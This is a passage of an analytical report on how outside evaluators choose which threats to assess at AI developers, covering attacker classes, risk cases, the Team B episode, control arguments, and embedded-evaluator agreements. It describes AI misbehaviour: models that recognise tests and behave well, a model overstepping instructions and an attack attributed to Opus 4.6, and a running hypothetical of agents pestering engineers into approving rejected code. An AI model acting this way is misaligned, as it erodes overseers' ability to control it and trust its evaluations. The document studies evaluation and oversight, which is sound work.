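| Attacker | Roughly comparable to |
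|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| Cybercrime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| The most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

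They matched the classes of attacker with five levels of security, each intended to stop one class, and catalogued 38 methods of attack. They thought protection against the most capable class would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

A company can't edit RAND's attacker classes to suit its defences, and using the same classes makes companies easier to compare. But each company still decides which class it will try to stop. When Anthropic adopted stricter security rules in May 2025, for example, it disclosed that they excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that target the company specifically, so an evaluator can see which attackers it doesn't claim to stop. In nuclear security, the government decides which attackers a site must be able to stop and takes responsibility for more capable ones. It is much less clear who would protect an AI company's weights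 from a foreign intelligence service.

The classes cover only theft, so they don't describe customers who misuse a model through an ordinary account. They measure attackers' ability, not their intentions, and that ability changes as AI tools improve. A lone professional with $10,000 can probably do more now than in 2024. The IAEA suggests reviewing a design basis threat every 12 to 18 months, and the abilities of attackers who use AI may change faster than those of people who break into nuclear plants.

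### Putting an AI system on trial

An adversary estimate describes an opponent and leaves others to decide whether the system is safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a third-party red team go further and write a risk case, a full argument that the system's risk is unacceptable. The regulator would weigh this against the developer's safety case, a process the paper compares to putting the AI system on trial.

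Clymer and colleagues propose a risk case because, as Leveson observed, safety arguments often leave out important threats and evaluators may not notice. Unlike Haddon-Cave's risk case, which is a safety case under a new name, theirs is a second document written by different people. They want the two sides to reply to each other several times and meet in person. Their model is the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, in which outside experts deliberate and vote, members of the public can often take part, and discussion that reveals no trade secrets goes on the public record. Regulators could fund the red teams so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

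The proposal gives someone a clear reason to look for what the developer missed. A reviewer can do the job by confirming nine known risk pathways, but someone writing a risk case has little to say without finding a tenth. The proposal is also more ambitious than the counter-cases against DeepMind, which were limited to the claim that the company had failed to justify its conclusion.

The comparison with a trial could mislead people about the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator will allow a launch only if the chance of a catastrophe is below 0.1%, the example threshold that Clymer and colleagues use. The developer shows that the pathways it has listed add up to 0.05%. The red team then finds another pathway with a probability of 0.2%. The total is now about 0.25%, so the regulator should refuse permission. In a criminal court, a 0.2% chance of guilt would be far too low to convict. A regulator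 who expected the red team to meet a prosecutor's standard of proof would approve systems that should fail, and a weak risk case might make a weak safety case look good.

Clymer and colleagues leave open whether the red team should list its own threats before it sees the safety case. They also accept that any red team will miss some threats. They want a developer that relies on a red team to argue that the team is competitive with malicious users, which means working out who those users are and what resources they have. A risk case or safety case that relies on a red team therefore needs an adversary estimate.

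### Team A and Team B

In 1976 the CIA ran something close to a trial of separate estimates, and the result shows how badly a separate estimate can go wrong. American intelligence agencies wrote an official estimate of Soviet nuclear forces every year. Critics thought the agencies were complacent, and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter had pointed out that official forecasts in the 1960s repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. A board of presidential advisers asked for a competing estimate, and George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, agreed.

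Three panels of outsiders had access to the same secret information as the CIA's analysts, who became known as Team A. Two panels studied air defence and missile accuracy. The third studied Soviet aims, and is the one people usually mean by Team B. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, chaired it. This panel concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the CIA had wrongly assumed they thought about such a war as Americans did.

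Team B was independent of the CIA in most ways that matter here. Its members chose their own assumptions, and the CIA couldn't make them change their conclusions. But many of those conclusions were wrong. Anne Hessing Cahn reports in *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993) that the panel expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it had 235. Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst and diplomat, reviewed the declassified record in 2003 and concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate had proved wrong, and that its corrections always made the threat look larger.

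Much of the trouble began with the choice of members. Team B's own report acknowledged that they were known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. In 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee criticised the panel for representing too narrow a range of opinion. Pipes defended the panel in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth* (1986), arguing that Team A already represented the other view, so a balanced Team B would have defeated the purpose. He also maintained that the panel had been right about how Soviet generals thought.

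Pipes has a point about balance, because an advocate is supposed to make one side's case. He also had some support for his complaint that American analysts projected their own thinking onto the Soviet Union. But John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet officials and officers for *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995) and concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much the leadership was deterred from using nuclear weapons. This finding counts against Team B's conclusion more than against the CIA's.

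The official estimates had errors too. An internal CIA review in 1989 found that from 1974 to 1986 they had consistently overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. Team B erred in the same direction by more, so a president who averaged the two teams' estimates would have ended up further from the truth than one who relied on Team A alone.

Team B made one argument that evaluators of AI are also tempted to make. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways to find submarines without using sound, but American intelligence had found no such system in service. Team B thought this absence was hard to understand and suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed a system that nobody had detected.

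Suppose an analyst starts out 25% sure that the system exists, and thinks American intelligence would have a 60% chance of spotting it if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

(0.25 × 0.4) / (0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75) = 0.1 / 0.85,

or about 12%. If the chance of spotting it were only 10%, the probability would fall to 23%. A fruitless search can be very weak evidence, but it should still lower the probability a little, unless an innocent adversary would have been more likely to leave suspicious traces than a guilty one. A team that becomes more worried each time it finds nothing has stopped learning from its evidence.

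A sponsor can reduce the risk of another Team B by choosing members for their knowledge rather than their likely conclusions, or by appointing a second panel that leans the other way. It can also ask for numbers with dates, such as the forecast of 500 bombers in 1984, which anyone could check. A claim that a secret system for finding submarines exists is harder to test, because nobody could ever fully rule it out.

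### What each kind of assessment is good for

Nobody appears to have compared these kinds of assessment on the same AI system, so the comparison below is a judgement based on how people have used them.

| Assessment | Omissions it tends to catch | Cost | Information needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the developer's case | Weak evidence and missing steps in the argument, but few missing threats | Lowest; METR wrote its first draft on Opus 4.6 in two weeks | The case and the evidence behind it | Accepting the developer's list of threats |
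| Blind threat assessment | Threats the developer never listed, including accidents | A few extra days, or a second team | Facts about the system, without the argument | Time wasted on impossible threats; blind spots shared with the developer |
| Risk case | Any omission large enough to change the decision | Highest; as much expert effort as the safety case | The developer's evidence, plus the authors' own tests | Exaggeration |
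| Adversary estimate | Attackers and methods the developer assumed away, but not accidents | Four to six weeks for one bank; permanent intelligence staff for a government | Sources that the defender doesn't control | Misjudged aims, or preparing for the previous attacker |

An adversary estimate is most useful against theft and deliberate misuse. It would not have helped the pupil who asked the chemistry tutor how to clean a lab coat, because neither he nor the tutor meant any harm. It can also be cheap per system, since the same criminals threaten every developer and one estimate can serve them all. A regulator with a small budget could reasonably commission a shared estimate of human attackers every year, ask for a short blind assessment of each important system, and save risk cases for the few decisions where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

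### When the adversary is the model

People who estimate the threat from human attackers can have their own sources. A government can intercept terrorists' messages, and a company that studies threats to banks can read criminals' forums. The IAEA advises against relying on any single source. But when the suspected adversary is a model whose weights the developer keeps secret, the developer holds most of the evidence, including the training data, the scoring rules that determined which behaviour was rewarded, the unreleased versions, and the records of what the model does inside the company. Outsiders may see little more than the public product.

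METR's assessment of four companies came close to an adversary estimate of this kind, but the companies supplied much of the evidence. Team B similarly relied on files collected by the intelligence agencies whose estimate it was challenging, though its members drew their own conclusions.

The nuclear approach to motive offers a partial solution. The IAEA says a government should consider writing a design basis threat when it faces a highly capable attacker whose intentions it doesn't know. That is a fair description of an advanced AI model. The model also resembles an insider, meaning someone who has authorised access. A design basis threat covers insiders as well as intruders.

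Clymer and colleagues describe a "control" argument, which assumes that some models will pursue the best strategy available to them for causing a catastrophe, and is meant to show that the developer's restrictions would stop them. The evaluator then needs to know the model's capabilities and the strength of the restrictions, but not the model's goals, which are where the developer's private evidence matters most.

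This standard becomes harder to meet as models improve, because a sufficiently capable model might get past any restrictions that leave it useful. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely increasingly on arguments that a model is trustworthy even though it could do serious harm. Those arguments depend heavily on the model's aims, and an outside evaluator will again need the developer's evidence to assess them.

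The evaluator can run her adversary again, which no intelligence agency could do with the Soviet Union. She can put copies of the model in the same situation a thousand times, change one detail, and see what it does. Anthropic revised its account of the 2026 break-ins after experiments like these, and an outsider with the same access could check the experiments. The main difficulty is that the model may recognise a test and behave well. A clean result should then reassure her only slightly, as with the search for the Soviet system, but it isn't evidence of a hidden plot.

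She also has less time, because an adversary that the developer retrains every few months can change faster than any official estimate can be revised. Evidence that one version had no harmful aims may not apply to the next, particularly if the developer has changed what it rewards in training.

How outsiders get the developer's records may matter as much as how many they get. Suppose a model seriously oversteps its instructions in one of every 10,000 internal conversations. An evaluator who draws 30,000 conversations at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one such case, since 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. If the developer chooses the 30,000, the evaluator can't calculate that chance, because even an honest developer will probably look where it expects trouble. But random selection helps only if someone reading the case recognises it, and Anthropic's first search of its own test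 records missed the attack by Opus 4.6.

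## Do contracts, standards and laws let evaluators choose their own threats?

An evaluator who wants to choose their own sample of a developer's internal records usually needs the developer's permission. Until recently, few evaluators had enough access to a company to ask for it. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes an older arrangement in which outside teams choose their own methods but apply them to a fixed subject, "a particular frontier capability".

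In late 2026, several evaluators signed contracts to work inside AI companies, while governments and researchers wrote rules for outside assessment. Suppose an evaluator named Leila suspects that a company's AI agents have learned to wear down the engineers who approve their code. When an engineer rejects a change, the agent resubmits it every few minutes with a slightly different explanation until the engineer gives in. The company's safety case relies on those approvals but doesn't mention the tactic. Would these arrangements let Leila investigate it anyway?

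### Rules from governments

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies some of the threats to be assessed, rather than leaving that choice to developers or evaluators. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also agree to look for other large-scale risks themselves. They must use independent external evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

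Leila could argue that her suspicion belongs under loss of control, since the agents are weakening the company's oversight of them. If the company disagreed, she would have no clear right to add a risk of her own. The code also leaves open what "appropriate" access means, so she might get permission to test for loss of control but never see the approval records.

In September 2026, Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. It is voluntary, although President Trump called it "morally binding", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. OpenAI describes its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", in a statement that ITPro quotes. A safety control is a defence against a danger that someone at the company has already thought of. Nothing in OpenAI's description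 obliges it to let an assessor look for controls it lacks, which might include a limit on resubmissions.

State legislation can give the choice of threats to different parties. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let private organisations certify developers, with each organisation using its own plan for dealing with serious risks. Certified developers would have gained a defence in some lawsuits. The plan would have come from outside the developer, but a developer could have looked for the organisation with the least demanding one. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would mainly have created a public register of auditors and rules for their conduct, so it would have affected who could audit more than which threats they looked for.

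Under any audit law, including Illinois's SB 315, an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own safety framework is limited to the threats in that framework.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious system. In a frontier AI audit, as the paper defines it, a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor would have secure access to non-public information. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI companies and could gain from a larger market for audits.

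The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, according to how much confidence a reader can place in the result:

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
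| AAL-3 | Conclusions that take still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters to the result | Not yet feasible |

The levels mainly measure how much the auditor has to trust the company. Leila's problem arises even though the company hasn't lied to her. An auditor could verify every statement in the safety case, including that an engineer approves each change, and still not ask how the agents get those approvals. Higher levels would probably help, since the auditor would examine more of the company's systems and a wider range of risks, but being able to detect deception doesn't tell Leila which threats to examine.

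Brundage and colleagues' proposal goes some way towards making the choice of threats independent of the developer. They want audits to cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. A developer could then no longer keep a whole category out of an audit by omitting it from its safety case. Unintended behaviour includes errors that harm a user, so that category would have covered the chemistry tutor's advice about bleach, which the university evaluators missed.

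Within each category, the auditor verifies the company's claims and compares its practices with its own policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. If none of these mentions agents that pester engineers, Leila has no claim to verify and no standard to apply. The paper also says that auditors should define their own metrics and criteria, choose their methods, and adjust the scope as issues emerge. Metrics and criteria determine how an auditor measures a danger and how much of it she will accept. Leila could count more than one worn-down engineer a month as a failure, but only if someone had already put that danger on the list.

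The freedom to adjust the scope is more useful to Leila, because she could follow up her suspicion once something in the records supported it. It helps less with threats that leave no obvious trace in the records she is already reading. A blind stage before the auditor reads the company's claims would largely fix this.

### Employee-level access at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators into the company. By 15 October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

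Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted content. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, so METR may have gained these rights through negotiation. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

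Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. This may be the most important term for finding new threats. If Leila were one of the six, she could ask an engineer how often the agents resubmit rejected work and then check the answer in the company's systems, even if nobody had agreed to that question in advance.

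Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers of access that the company is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio therefore starts from the developer's case, much as METR did in its reviews. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Anthropic is also arranging for Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, to evaluate its models and test them adversarially.

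Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. Unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own examiners, a practice that CNA notes experts have criticised. A company can influence which threats get attention just by inviting an organisation known for studying some of them.

### Narrower scopes at OpenAI

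OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" on the same day as Amodei. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November give evaluators considerably less access. The table compares these agreements to Anthropic's arrangements with METR and SecureBio.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to that of the company's risk assessment staff | No veto; narrow redactions |
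| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Limited | Needs approval |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Versions of the model from that run, samples of its behaviour, and monitoring records | After redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
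| Transluce at OpenAI | The company's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | After redactions; nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR can choose what to investigate at OpenAI only within the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to the announcement that thezvi quotes. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, but this phase doesn't include that. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on an agreement about its scope.

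Restricting METR to one training run also limits the threats it can find. Suppose a program accepts or rejects each change during training, and the agents meet human engineers only afterwards. An agent can't wear down a program, so Leila could search the whole run without seeing the behaviour she suspects. OpenAI would have put the relevant evidence out of her reach without forbidding her to investigate the threat.

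Apollo might do better with this threat. One of its four claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and an engineer's approval is a control that an agent could subvert. Apollo would still have to decide whether pestering counts as subversion. It would also have trouble learning about the pestering from the engineers. OpenAI must approve the employees Apollo speaks to, and the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports.

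Even after an approved conversation, Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule is defensible because an engineer's casual remark can be wrong, but it also gives OpenAI time to prepare a response before readers learn about the issue.

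Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find blind spots. She also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An evaluator who already knows which documents to request can manage without them. Otherwise the messages matter more, because staff often complain to one another about a problem long before anyone writes a report on it.

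OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to "key, relevant and timely safety claims". Her defence is fair if the purpose is to check claims, but it doesn't address the complaint that assessors should also be able to find problems about which OpenAI has made no claim.

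Transluce's contract lets it expose some of these limits. Its staff can request further access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and Transluce will publish what it asked for, what it got and how any refusal affected its conclusions. Transluce can also take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full findings, including those it can't publish.

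Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the minimum conditions for outside evaluations. If every evaluator did the same, readers could compare assessments without piecing together the terms from blog posts and news reports. But an evaluator could fully disclose that the developer chose every threat, and the assessment would still cover only those threats. As with the tests on banks, readers would also learn a lot from seeing which proposed threats the developer rejected.

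It is too early to judge OpenAI's programme by its results. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, and Transluce's six weeks of work were not due to start until early December. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader follow-up assessment in early 2027, which would include how test results affect decisions to release a model. OpenAI says it wants the assessors to find failures it may not have anticipated. A published finding about a danger outside all the agreed scopes would be one sign that it means this.

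### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also learn about threats from employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, three former OpenAI employees said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied their allegations. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) recounts that the Wall Street Journal had already reported their dismissal.

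Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, linked their dismissal to contact with evaluators. Both had worked on the response to the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak wrote that the only reason the company gave was his communication with METR, and that it did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes both accounts.

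The third, Jasmine Wang, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for a different reason, accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards. She still thought the company's explanations didn't make sense, and warned colleagues that they could be dismissed next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

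OpenAI said on 1 October that its investigation had confirmed that the three employees "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Straits Times reports that the alleged violations included work involving an outside evaluation organisation. OpenAI later told NPR that each employee had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond that work. In an internal memo it shared with NPR, OpenAI said that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the recommendations in the three employees' open letter, which included continuing to work with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

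The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator useful information. A company has to be able to enforce such rules, because evaluators who work with several developers could pass one developer's secrets to another. But if the rules are vague or the company doesn't explain what someone did wrong, a careful employee may tell evaluators as little as possible.

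Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but the relationship has continued. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system, and in November OpenAI announced its new agreement with METR. The chilling effect that the three described in their letter is harder to check, because it would consist of conversations that never took place. Nobody has published evidence of how often OpenAI's staff spoke to evaluators before and after October.

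The danger for Leila is that the engineer most likely to know about the pestering is the one who gave in. He would have to admit to an outsider, shortly after colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute about outsiders, that he approved code he had already rejected. He will probably answer politely if she asks the right questions, but he isn't likely to volunteer the story.

### Payment and the next invitation

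An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid unwelcome questions. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and office space. Other financial ties may be larger than a fee. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, and Goodfire turned it down.

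Refusing payment leaves the evaluator dependent on the company for access. This can affect the choice of threats even if she cares only about safety. Suppose Leila has time to investigate one threat. If she picks one that the company wants examined, she has a 10% chance of finding a serious problem and a 90% chance of an invitation to return. If she investigates the pestering, she has a 20% chance of finding a serious problem, but the company would be embarrassed and would invite her back with only 60% probability. She expects to find another 0.5 serious problems, on average, if she returns. The expected totals are:

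- the welcome threat: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55 problems
- the unwelcome threat: 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.50 problems

So she investigates the welcome threat, although the unwelcome one is twice as likely to reveal a serious problem now. With these invented probabilities, she should choose the unwelcome threat only if she expects to find, on average, less than one third of a problem on later visits. The same reasoning may apply on each visit, so she may never investigate the pestering.

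Some effects of this dependence are on record. METR, for example, admitted that it was slower to contest redactions in its four-company assessment. According to thezvi, Balesni wrote that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors bargaining over small improvements in access and scope. But nobody has shown that METR or any other evaluator dropped a particular threat to protect its access. This is plausible but would be difficult to detect from outside, because evaluators don't normally publish the questions they decided not to investigate.

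Brundage and colleagues want researchers to explore payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. A pooled fund is one way to separate payment from the company's approval. All developers would pay into it, perhaps in proportion to their spending on computing, and an independent board would choose and pay the evaluators.

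The fund would most help evaluators that can't afford to work unpaid, and it might allow more organisations to enter the field. It would do little to change Leila's calculation, which doesn't involve money. To change that, the board would also need the power to send an evaluator back to a company that didn't want her. If Leila had a 90% chance of returning whichever threat she chose, the pestering, which is the unwelcome threat, would come out ahead by 0.65 problems to 0.55, and she would investigate it. A voluntary agreement could include such a guarantee for a fixed number of years, but a company could decline to renew it, so a lasting guarantee would probably have to come from law.
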